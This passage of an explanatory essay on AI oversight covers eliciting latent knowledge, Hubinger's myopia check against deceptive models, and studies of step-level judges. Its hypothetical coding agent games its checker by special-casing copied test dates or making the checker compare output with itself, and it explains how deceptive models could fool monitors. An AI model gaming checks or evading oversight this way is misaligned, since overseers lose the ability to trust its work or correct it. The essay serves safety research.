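People can label only the cases they understand, such as the first two here, and the reporters agree on those. Training on these labels therefore doesn't favor the translator. If people make even one mistake, training favors the simulator, because it copies the mistake. This is the same problem as with the two coding agents, except that the reporters differ in how they answer questions.

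A natural improvement is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then say what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. A viewer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copied this viewer would get the answer wrong in training.

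But a reporter could simulate a much more careful viewer who checks all hundred. It would pass this training and still fail when the vault used a trick that no person could have thought of. Christiano and his co-authors also considered giving people AI assistance, and having them adopt whatever picture of the world best predicted the videos. They found counterexamples to these as well, and concluded that better data wouldn't be enough and that training would also need some built-in preference for the translator.

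All these counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method in which one researcher proposes a training strategy and another looks for any plausible case where it fails, however unlikely. The report therefore doesn't show that real networks usually learn the human simulator, and it says it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. It also acknowledges that it has no precise account of what correct translation is, or even of why one should always exist. In an easy case, the predictor might record what is at each position in space, and the translator would only have to find the diamond and check whether its position is inside the vault.

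In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards a solution or would clearly understand why the problem is hard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the organisation's current, broader plan. ARC hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model during training, flag deceptive alignment and reward hacking, and train against those flags. It also hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe.

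One optional part of the plan is a tool for telling whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". In the vault, the diamond normally appears on camera because it is there, and the tool might detect when it appeared for some other reason. Another ingredient is a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world. Even with a complete view of the model's algorithms, people would still have to specify what they want. The plan describes what would be achieved if its ingredients work as hoped, so the worst-case problem still appears to be open in 2026.

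### How much of the objective comes back in

Asking about facts has an advantage over asking about aims. People can check where the diamond is in thousands of easy cases and use them as training data. It is much harder to collect examples in which somebody already knows a network's objective.

Beliefs and aims are difficult to separate, though. To infer what a chess program believes from its moves, we had to assume that it was trying to win. If it is trying to look like a human player, the same moves suggest different beliefs. A commenter who had argued that preferences can't in general be inferred from outputs objected that inferring beliefs seemed to face the same problem. Christiano answered that he doesn't need to know which ascription is correct, because a universal overseer must do at least as well as all the reasonable ones. This avoids choosing an objective, but it makes the overseer's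 job much bigger.

In its full form, informed oversight might include finding the objective. Christiano reasoned that if a malicious model knows its own goals, a universal overseer will know them too. So the full version requires less than finding the objective only when the system doesn't know its own goal. The narrow version does require less, because it only needs honest answers about things like diamonds.

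Neither version covers what the system will do later. The model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048 need not be planning anything today, so there may be no plan for an overseer to learn about. Hubinger raised the related problem that a search for ways to betray the overseer might happen during training and leave behind only a table of responses, and nobody would say that a table has beliefs. The overseer would therefore have to know the information used throughout training, as well as the information the finished model uses. Informed oversight could make feedback correct, but it isn't enough to provide assurance about new situations.

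### Checking for myopia

Hubinger's proposal is meant to provide assurance. He thinks that if somebody hands you a finished model and asks whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". A deceptive model would work against your tools, and a clean result would only show that the model isn't deceptive *yet*.

So Hubinger would look for something that has to happen before deception. A model that behaves well now in order to get what it wants later must care about something beyond its present output, so it isn't myopic. If an overseer keeps checking that the model is still myopic, it can step in before deception becomes possible. MONA trains with a myopic reward but doesn't verify that the resulting system is myopic. Hubinger's test would check this, and his earlier scheme, relaxed adversarial training, could use the same test.

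A reader objected that this view of finished models was too pessimistic. The reader argued that an overseer trained specifically to detect deception could become very good at it, unless the model is much smarter than the overseer. The disagreement is partly about how capable the model is, and the reader may well be right about a model that can barely deceive anyone.

Myopia is only one candidate for the property to check, and Hubinger set out conditions that any candidate should meet. For a model $M$, let $S(M)$ mean that it isn't catastrophic, $A(M)$ that it has the property, and $O(M)$ that the overseer thinks it has. There are two basic conditions:

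$$A(M) \rightarrow S(M)$$

$$S(M) \wedge O(M) \rightarrow A(M)$$

A model with the property must not be catastrophic, and the overseer must judge the property correctly in every non-catastrophic model it approves. Hubinger deliberately assumes nothing about how well the overseer would judge a catastrophic model, which might be trying to fool it. That leaves five kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Catastrophic? | Has the property? | Overseer approves? |
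|---|---|---|---|
| Usable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongly rejected | No | Yes | No |
| Harmless without the property | No | No | No |
| Detectably catastrophic | Yes | No | No |
| Undetectably catastrophic | Yes | No | Yes |

Training should stay with the usable models. If it drifts, it must first pass through what Hubinger calls the buffer zone, the models that the overseer rejects but that aren't yet dangerous. While it is there, every update has to lead away from the catastrophic models.

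He doesn't count detectably catastrophic models as part of the buffer. Early in training, a model might try to deceive the overseer and do it badly. The overseer objects, training continues, and the overseer stops objecting. The model may have learned to deceive well, even though it looks repaired. Repeated apparent repairs could convince developers that they will always get a warning, until a more capable model starts deceiving and hides it immediately.

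The property also has to be practical to check during training, and models that have it must perform nearly as well as other safe models. The performance requirement conflicts with the need for a buffer. A stricter property widens the buffer by ruling out more harmless models, but these may include the best performers.

### Training against the test

The main objection, which readers also raised to relaxed adversarial training, is that including the test in training may only teach the model to *appear* myopic. Hubinger agrees that this is a major concern, but again replies that the test only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. He thinks an easily verified property could keep overfitting manageable until then.

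He considered only requiring the model to pass the test, instead of training it to score as well as possible. He decided against this because he expected transparency to be hard enough that training would need a steady push towards it. He also expected many mesa-optimisers to benefit from gaming the test even if training never rewarded them for it.

The reply works only if the buffer exists and the overseer checks often enough to catch a model while it is in the buffer. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future training methods weren't gradual enough for this. A reader objected that people sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight to the end, so a training algorithm might too. Even with ordinary training, a small change in a network's parameters could produce a large change in how it works. Overfitting may also defeat the test without any intent to deceive, and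 experiments on training against a check can measure this.

Training also has to start from a safe model. Hubinger thought a randomly initialised network would probably qualify, since it is unlikely to understand its own training. He was less sure about starting with a trained language model and then trying to make it safe, which is how developers build today's chatbots. OpenAI found that o3 sometimes seemed to care about its own deployment. That finding came from one artificial test, but it suggests that a check for myopia might have to begin before safety training.

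Even a reliable test for myopia would not show that a model is useful or honest. The coding agent whose objective is its checker's approval could be perfectly myopic and still write a repair that works only on the three dates being tested. Hubinger intentionally uses a weak notion of safety here. The test would exclude catastrophic models, and ordinary training on behaviour would have to make the remaining ones useful and honest.

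Myopia is also a fact about the objective, since it concerns how far ahead the objective extends. An overseer could in principle learn this without learning what the system is pursuing, and that is a much smaller task than finding the whole objective. But evidence that the network predicts the future isn't enough to rule out myopia. As Byrnes argued about MONA, a system whose objective is approval for its next step has to predict what its auditor expects to happen afterwards. A myopic system and a scheming one could therefore make the same predictions, so the test would have to show that the myopic system's objective doesn't depend on whether they come true.

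## What each approach asks the overseer to judge

All four approaches rely on somebody's judgement, but the judgements differ greatly in size. An overseer who marks a repair line by line makes thousands of small judgements. Deciding what a system would pursue in situations nobody has tried is a much larger job, done rarely, and the verdict covers everything the system does afterwards. The approach that asks for less than the full objective has two rows in the table below, because learning what a system knows and checking one property of it are separate jobs.

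| Approach | Question for the overseer | Evidence needed | How often | Expertise | Cost of one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging each step | Is this step valid, and is the reason for it acceptable? | The task and the steps so far | Every step that gets a score | The subject of the task | Training rewards a bad step, and later steps may build on it |
| Approving actions in advance | Will this action help more than the alternatives? | The situation, the proposal and any justification, but no results | Every action used in training | The subject, plus enough of the project to make a forecast | Training slightly strengthens a bad habit or weakens a good one |
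| Finding the objective | Does the system have an objective, what is it, and would it be good everywhere? | Behaviour in many situations, and probably the internals | Once per model, and again after more training | Reading networks, plus judgement about unfamiliar situations | A bad system goes into use, or a good one goes to waste |
| Learning what the system knows | What does the system know about this action that the overseer doesn't? | Honest answers drawn from the system's internals | Every action that matters | Building a tool that translates the internals, and testing it | The overseer approves an action despite knowledge in the system that it is bad |
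| Checking one property | Does the system still have the property, such as myopia? | The internals | Repeatedly during training | Reading networks | Training may pass the point where the check still works |

An overseer who approves actions in advance only has to rank the options correctly. Small scoring errors matter only when two options have similar scores, as the thorough and easy tests did in the two-step example.

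An overseer who looks for the objective has to determine whether the system has one, what it is, and when pursuing it would lead to something other than the intended result. The last question is open-ended. Even after establishing that a coding agent's objective is its checker's approval, the overseer would still have to work out when the checker would approve broken code or reject working code, across all the jobs the agent might ever get.

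### Forty steps to repair the date function

Suppose a coding agent takes 40 steps to repair the date-counting function, and an overseer marks each one. All the figures in this example are illustrative. The overseer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps. If these false alarms are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a harmless run is:

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

So an overseer who is right about 98% of sound steps still flags more than half of all harmless runs.

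Now suppose the agent takes three bad steps. It opens the file that contains the checker's tests, copies out the three test dates, and writes a special case for them. The overseer has a 0.8 chance of catching each bad step. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one is:

$$1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$$

But the misses may have a common cause. An overseer who doesn't realise that the file belongs to the checker may see all three steps as ordinary work. If the overseer either catches all three or misses all three, the chance of noticing anything is still 80%, and marking more steps doesn't raise it. In 1,000 such runs, the overseer notices nothing in about 8 if the misses are independent, and in about 200 if they have a common cause.

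Most flags will also be false. If one run in 20 contains the three bad steps, 1,000 runs will produce about 576 flags, of which only about 50 will be on bad runs. This is less of a problem because each flag points to a particular step, which a second reader can check without reading the other 39.

A test for a bad objective gives one verdict on the whole system. Suppose one system in 20 has a bad objective, and a test catches 90% of the bad systems but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 systems:

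| Test result | Bad systems | Good systems | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Passed | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

A flagged system is therefore probably fine, although it is much more likely to be bad than it was before the test. Developers could run a second test on the 140 flagged systems. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 81% of the systems that failed both tests would be bad.

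The test reduces the share of bad systems from 5% to 0.6% among those that pass. However, each of the five bad systems that pass might go on to do a million jobs, while an overseer who marks steps gets another chance to notice a problem on every job. Real audits for hidden objectives have also had mixed success. If the bad systems recognise the test and pass as often as the good ones, the share stays at 5%.

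### Harm without a bad step

The overseer may also judge every step correctly and still approve a harmful run. Suppose the agent moves the checker's expected answers into a settings file, which makes them easier to maintain. Ten steps later, it writes a script that refreshes every settings file from the program's latest output, which saves work. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they make the checker compare the program's output with itself, so it will accept whatever the program produces.

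No single change in this run is objectionable on its own, so an overseer who judges each change separately can flag the run only by mistake. With a 2% false alarm rate per change, the overseer flags it 55% of the time, exactly as often as a harmless run, so a flag is no evidence of harm.

The overseer could notice the problem by asking what each change does in combination with all the earlier ones. The formula for process feedback allows this, because each score can depend on everything written so far. But this makes the judgement much less local, and short steps are less appealing if the overseer has to keep the whole project in mind to score them.

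Small risks can add up. If an overseer accepts any step with less than a 1% chance of causing harm, they would accept 40 steps with a 0.5% chance each, which together have about an 18% chance of causing harm. To avoid this, the overseer needs a limit on the risk of the whole run as well as a standard for each step.

### How well models find the faulty step

Researchers have measured how well models mark steps, mostly in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, all written by leading models. Expert annotators spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong, including steps that relied on an earlier mistake.

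The researchers then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's success rates on correct and wrong steps. Random guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, with 86.5% on individual steps, but scored only 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step or say that there wasn't one. The weakest models marked nearly every step correct. One model accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input.

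GPT-5's results also suggest that the 55% figure is too pessimistic. GPT-5's averages imply that it wrongly flagged at least 5% of the correct steps. The solutions had about nine steps on average, so if its false alarms were independent, it would have flagged over a third of the flawless solutions. It flagged at most about 14% of them, so its false alarms must have clustered in some of the solutions.

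Unfortunately, misses seem to cluster too. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 research-level proofs that mathematicians had refereed. There were 16 proofs with 24 known errors, so the figures are rough. Reading each proof directly, the model found 54% of the errors. When the researchers ran it several times and counted an error as found if any run caught it, the share found hardly changed. If the misses had been independent, a second run would have found about half of the remaining errors. Pandit and colleagues similarly found that letting a smaller model vote on each step up to 16 times made little difference. Letting it reason for longer helped much more.

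Barkallah and colleagues had the model rewrite each proof as self-contained pieces, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check them separately. This raised the share of errors found to 66%, and to 71% with repeated runs. In one olympiad proof, an early result showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as though it meant all the nonzero members had the same sign. The error is much easier to see with the two statements side by side. This supports Ought's preference for pieces that make sense alone, though checking pieces separately would do less to catch harm that appears only when they are combined.

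The method is still far from reliable on full research papers. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 papers that their authors had later corrected, which contained 109 known errors. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, missed about 40% of the errors even after eight runs, and raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. Some of those objections may have been right, since the authors may not have found every mistake.

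A missed error can matter a great deal because, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, one wrong assertion can make a whole proof fail even when the rest is locally valid.

To mark a step, the overseer needs to know the subject as well as logic. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed proofs that a careful model accepted because they made false mathematics look rigorous in an area outside its knowledge. The gap between models is smaller on competition problems. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent. With better instructions, some of the small models matched the leading ones.

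Pandit and colleagues also found that, on most problems, a model graded its own steps correctly more often than it wrote them correctly. This gives some support to Lindner's argument that judging is easier than inventing, at least in mathematics.

### How well people do

These measurements use human judgment as the standard, but people often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to mark 18 solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. The largest source of disagreement was how to treat ideas that a model tried and then dropped.

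In *ARBOR* (2026), four language-model researchers checked reasoning steps that an automatic method had flagged as failures. They confirmed 110 of the 176 flags on which they reached a decision. For about one in eight of the steps where a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, they couldn't decide from the text.

Predicting a model's behaviour from its reasoning seems harder still. The annotators who tried this for *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found it exhausting, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. One annotator spent over an hour on the examples without finding a consistent strategy. Part of the difficulty may be that readers misjudge which steps matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 people did barely better than chance at picking the earlier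 sentence that had influenced a later one.

### Judges who know the answer

The main experiment by Yeadon and colleagues asked whether a judge who knows the right answer gets better at checking the reasoning. Eight models judged 237 solutions to 79 physics questions, of which 107 contained an error. In 24 of those, the final answer was right anyway. The judges saw different amounts of information:

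| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy at detecting an error | First wrong step found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden | 61% | 20% |
| The whole solution | 64% | 26% |
| The whole solution and the right answer | 80% | 38% |

The judges varied widely around these averages. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 84% when given the whole solution and no answer. When judging one step at a time, it flagged only 3% of sound solutions, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash flagged 82%. A strong judge can therefore avoid most of the false alarms in the date-function example.

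Knowing the right answer raised the share of errors the judges detected by 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. For the 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer, detection fell by 8 points, though with so few solutions the true effect could be zero. The judges seem to have compared the answers more than they checked the steps.

The researchers tested this by telling the judges that a solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The judges' detection rate for flawed solutions was then 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. Fable 5's rate fell from 83% with no answer to 19% with the wrong one. In some cases, a judge given no answer had correctly identified the first wrong step. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the same judge passed these solutions more than half the time.

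Conversely, the judges flagged more sound solutions when the researchers presented a wrong answer as the correct one. The share they flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a correct step in the middle of the working.

Uesato and colleagues warned that someone who grades a step may be relying on how things turned out. Yeadon and colleagues show how strong this effect can be, at least in models. Their finding is a good argument for hiding results from whoever judges the steps, as approval in advance does. The judge then loses any help the results could give, but results are sometimes wrong. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers they considered incorrect or physically defective.

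These were ordinary mistakes, and nobody had optimized the solutions to get past a judge. Only two of the 24 right answers lacked a valid argument, while the other 22 contained slips that didn't affect the result. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a judge would miss deliberate cheating.

### Feedback based on a mistaken belief

An overseer who knows exactly what they want can still give bad feedback if they are wrong about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball and people judged it by watching a video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback, so training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

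Lang and Forré propose to credit the feedback to what the overseer *thinks* the system did. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether code works or has a security flaw. Let $R(\omega)$ be how much the overseer values feature $\omega$. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly the feature is present in the behaviour $\xi$, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the overseer believes it is present after seeing the observation $o$. The true value of the behaviour and the overseer's feedback are then:

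$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega)$$

$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

The values $R(\omega)$ are the same in both, so any difference comes from the overseer's beliefs.

In one of their examples, a coding agent's overseer fails to notice a security flaw. Suppose, using invented values, that working code is worth 2 and a security flaw is worth −5. If the agent writes working code with a flaw, the code's true value is −3, but the overseer misses the flaw and rates the code 2.

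An engineer who assumes that the overseer saw everything, and who knows that working code is worth 2, will conclude that security flaws don't lower the code's value. One who knows what the overseer believed will attribute the 2 to the working code alone, but still can't tell what the overseer thinks of security flaws. Lang and Forré point out that the feedback would fit equally well with an overseer who *likes* them.

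The solution is to show the overseer another piece of working code, with a flaw that they do notice. The overseer gives it −3, so the engineer can work out that a flaw is worth −5. The engineer can then correct the first score without the overseer having to find the flaw in the first piece of code.

This only works if the engineer knows what the overseer believed each time. Lang and Forré admit that nobody could specify this exactly, and suggest using large pretrained models to build an approximation flexible enough to include the overseer's real beliefs. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion. The overseer also has to notice that kind of flaw sometimes, because otherwise no feedback will show how much they dislike it.

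Christiano's informed oversight would deal with the same problem by giving the overseer the missing knowledge. Lang and Forré instead leave the overseer's mistaken beliefs in place and change how engineers interpret the feedback. Their method may be easier to apply to finished code than to approval in advance, where the relevant beliefs are about a future the overseer has only imagined.

### Where values enter

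Step feedback depends more on values as it moves from judging whether a step is valid to judging whether the reason for it is acceptable. Overseers can check whether 1900 was a leap year without relying on their values. But whether an agent should open the checker's tests to make a careful repair depends partly on what risks people are willing to accept, so two overseers who agree on every fact may mark that step differently.

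People also seem to scrutinise reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a moral verdict that a model had reached about a picture and a short text, along with its reasoning. Each person saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had planted errors in some of the examples:

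| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing an important step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

People who agreed more strongly with the verdict were less likely to report an error, though the influence could run either way, since noticing an error might also make someone disagree. Confident wording lowered detection without making people agree more. These were quick judgements by online workers, so trained overseers might do better. But missing steps, the fault people noticed least, were also the most common fault when the researchers examined six models' own reasoning.

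An overseer who approves actions in advance has to predict what each action will lead to and decide how good that would be, then combine both judgments in a single score. If the agent proposes to replace the whole date library instead of one line, a low score might mean that the overseer expects the replacement to fail, or expects it to work but doesn't think it is worth a week of disruption. To find out whether the overseer forecasts well, developers would need to ask for the prediction separately.

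Finding the objective requires the most value judgment. The overseer has to decide whether the system has an objective, what it is, and whether it would be good in every situation. The first two questions are about the system, but the third also depends on what people would want in situations they have never considered. Two overseers could agree that a system's objective is to keep its users satisfied and still disagree about whether to release the system, because one worries more that it will flatter users.

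Learning what the system knows delays value judgments the longest. People who disagree about how much a diamond is worth can still agree on whether it is in the vault. They apply their values afterwards, when deciding what to do about the answer. Checking for myopia is similar, although Hubinger's scheme also requires somebody to decide what counts as catastrophic. People with different values should agree on this more easily if the category stays as narrow as he intends.

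## Is there an objective to recover?

Anyone who tries to find a system's objective assumes that it has one and that evidence can identify it. But different objectives can produce identical behaviour in every possible situation, not only in training. Looking inside the system may help if the network contains something that works as an objective.

### Different rewards, the same best behaviour

Several reward functions often explain a system's behaviour equally well. For example, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which hints can be added to a reward to help agents learn faster without changing the best behaviour.

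Slides by Klassen (2016) describe a bicycle that has to travel along a row of four positions to a goal just past the last one. Each move between positions, forward or back, earns a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. Suppose the designers add a bonus of 3 for every forward move between positions but leave the reward for the final move at 100. The bicycle can now go forward and back forever, gaining 1 per round trip, without reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

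A safer hint gives each position a "potential" and rewards only the change in potential. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9, each forward move between positions gains an extra 3 and each move back loses an extra 3:

| | Original reward | Bonus for forward moves | Reward with potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
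| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| First position straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

Going back and forth now lowers the total by as much as it did originally. The potentials add 9 to the total for every route the bicycle can take from the first position to the goal, so the best route stays the same.

In general, let $\Phi(s)$ be the potential of situation $s$, and let $s'$ be the situation that follows action $a$. The extra reward, with discount $\gamma$, is:

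$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. With the extra reward, it becomes:

$$Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)$$

The change depends on the situation but not on the action, so the best action stays the best. (In the bicycle example, which has no discounting, the goal's potential adds a further 9 to every total.) Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant also leaves the best action unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any other change might alter the best behaviour, unless we know more about the environment.

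Someone who watches the bicycle ride straight to the goal therefore can't tell whether its objective is only to arrive or also to make progress on the way. This ambiguity is mostly harmless for an overseer, because two agents that acted perfectly on the two rewards could behave alike however the environment responded to their actions.

The ambiguity about the lamp and the button is different, because adding a second switch would show which one the system is pursuing. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour in a given task the same. It also discusses earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. More varied tests can therefore rule out many wrong guesses about the objective, as long as the agent is good at achieving it.

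### When the agent may be making mistakes

If an agent might be making mistakes, more tests may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the agent does in each situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

All the agent's skill goes into the planner, along with all its biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the reward and the planner. Their paper is about inferring what people want, but the problem is the same for the coding agent that repairs the date function. At least four descriptions fit an agent that always writes sound repairs:

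| Reward | Planner | Resulting description |
|---|---|---|
| High for working code | Picks the best action | It wants working code and is good at getting it |
| High for broken code | Picks the worst action | It wants broken code and always fails |
| Zero for everything | Produces this policy whatever the reward | It wants nothing |
| 1 for the action it takes in each situation, 0 for any other | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | It wants to do exactly what it does |

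The first two rows are mirror images. For any planner $p$, we can define a planner $-p$ that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward then gives the same policy:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Testing the agent in more situations can't distinguish between these descriptions, because they predict the same action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

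Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't justify choosing the first description by its simplicity, even though it seems simplest to most of us, at least if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the agent's policy takes 10,000 bits, and that 50 extra bits are enough either to run a planner on a reward or to build one of the strange descriptions from the policy. No description can be shorter than 9,950 bits, because we could then run it to produce the policy in fewer than 10,000. The description in which the agent wants nothing takes at most 10,050 bits, so it is within 100 bits of the shortest possible. The description in which the agent wants broken code is about as long as the first one, because it only adds two minus signs.

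They also conjecture that, for people, the sensible description is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to separate what people want from their mistakes and include how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs require a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the right answer has a one-character name. A simple AI system might have a sensible description as short as any other, but the version with both signs flipped would be about equally short.

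People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, called normative assumptions. For example, when someone fails at an achievable task, we don't usually infer that they wanted to fail.

The result is a bigger problem for a machine built to learn what people want than for an overseer. A machine that helps people achieve the wrong goal could do great harm. But an overseer who knew a coding agent's whole policy would know whether it ever fakes a repair, and wouldn't need to know why. Overseers need the objective because they see only some of the system's behaviour, and because the system may change.

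Suppose an agent that repairs code always treats 1900 as a leap year. It might be wrong about calendars, or its objective might include getting that year wrong. We can't tell which by watching it make more repairs, but we might by teaching it the correct rule, because an agent whose objective is working code should then stop making the mistake. So the overseer has to change the agent's abilities and see which parts of its behaviour stay the same.

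### What the internals could add

Researchers can use a network's internals to distinguish between some descriptions that fit its behaviour equally well. For example, the agent in the third row of the table could be a huge list of situations and responses that never compares repairs. If researchers find that the network scores several repairs and writes the one with the highest score, they can rule out such a list. They can then change the scores and check whether the choice changes too.

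Researchers can't prove that an agent maximises a reward rather than minimising its negative, because a program that picks the highest score makes the same choices as one that reverses every sign and picks the lowest. But once they have traced how the scores lead to a choice, their predictions are the same under either description.

Finding the scores is the hard part. If a network has been trained for one reward, training it further for another in the same environment changes its habits and stored information, as well as any objective it has. Comparing its parameters before and after the second round therefore doesn't isolate the objective, though it might help show where the objective is stored if the network had already learned how the environment works. This method also assumes that the network uses an objective to choose its actions, and it may not.

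### Doubts about a separate objective

We can understand the claim that a system has an objective in two broad ways. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On AXRP, Hubinger mentioned this approach but preferred to define an optimiser by its mechanism, which must include an internal search. The intentional stance is useful for many systems, including some that contain nothing like a search. Hubinger's definition gives an overseer a specific mechanism to look for, but a system may not have one.

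In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Shah said that many arguments about AI risk imagine a general intelligence that can pursue any objective plugged into it. He didn't think current systems worked like this. Reinforcement learning gives a network many rules of thumb that tended to bring high reward, and the network follows them without calculating which action will bring the most reward. He compared this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although people don't go through life working out how to leave the most.

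Shah still thought there was about a 70% chance that human-level AI would be a mesa-optimiser if researchers built it within about two decades using essentially current techniques. But he expected its aims and abilities to form a "mishmash" of heuristics that nobody could divide into an objective and an intelligence. Asked why this would make AI safer, he said he didn't know that it would, but it made him less confident in the original arguments.

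Matthew Barnett's forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* makes a similar objection to the definition itself. The definition requires an objective explicitly represented inside the system, but people mostly optimise implicitly. People therefore wouldn't count as mesa-optimisers, even though they are supposed to be the standard example.

A system can also pursue the wrong goal without any internal search. In a game where keys open chests, a small network might learn to always go to the nearest key. It would behave like a system whose objective is to collect keys, even when it already had more than it could use. An overseer who looked inside the network for a search and an objective would find neither, but the behaviour would still be wrong.

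Some replies to Barnett's post accepted that the practical worry is broader than mesa-optimisation. One used the term "malign generalisation" for harmful behaviour in new situations, whether or not the model does any search. Another reply defended the narrower idea. Its writer thought, but was uncertain, that all the most worrying models would do some search internally, at least to the extent that people do. If so, researchers might be able to divide a model into parts, either by design or with transparency tools, which would make its objective easier to check.

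A system can also be dangerous without fitting the definition perfectly. A network could be mostly rules of thumb and still contain a search that it uses on difficult problems. An overseer who found that search would learn something important without explaining the whole network, but finding it wouldn't provide the clean division into parts that Hubinger wanted for relaxed adversarial training.

### A network that plans

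The clearest test of these ideas comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. In training, the network gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

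The network learned from the reward alone, over two billion steps, and its design included no planning algorithm or explicit model of the game. Its behaviour still looked like planning. It sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level before pushing anything. When researchers gave it extra time to compute before its first move, it solved more levels and stopped making most of these early circles. It had apparently learned to circle to gain time to compute, despite the penalty for each step.

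In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used probes to predict where the network would push the boxes. The probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing the activations could also change where the boxes went, so the plan affected the network's behaviour. But the researchers tentatively concluded that the network didn't search among several plans. They tried to train a probe to read the value of each plan and failed. Extra computing time was also no more useful on levels that took a standard search algorithm longer to solve.

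In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how the network builds its plans. They examined its 96 "channels", grids of activations laid out like the game board, and found that 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In one of the "box down" channels, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will get pushed down.

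They checked this by erasing what the channels carried over from one step to the next. Erasing the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

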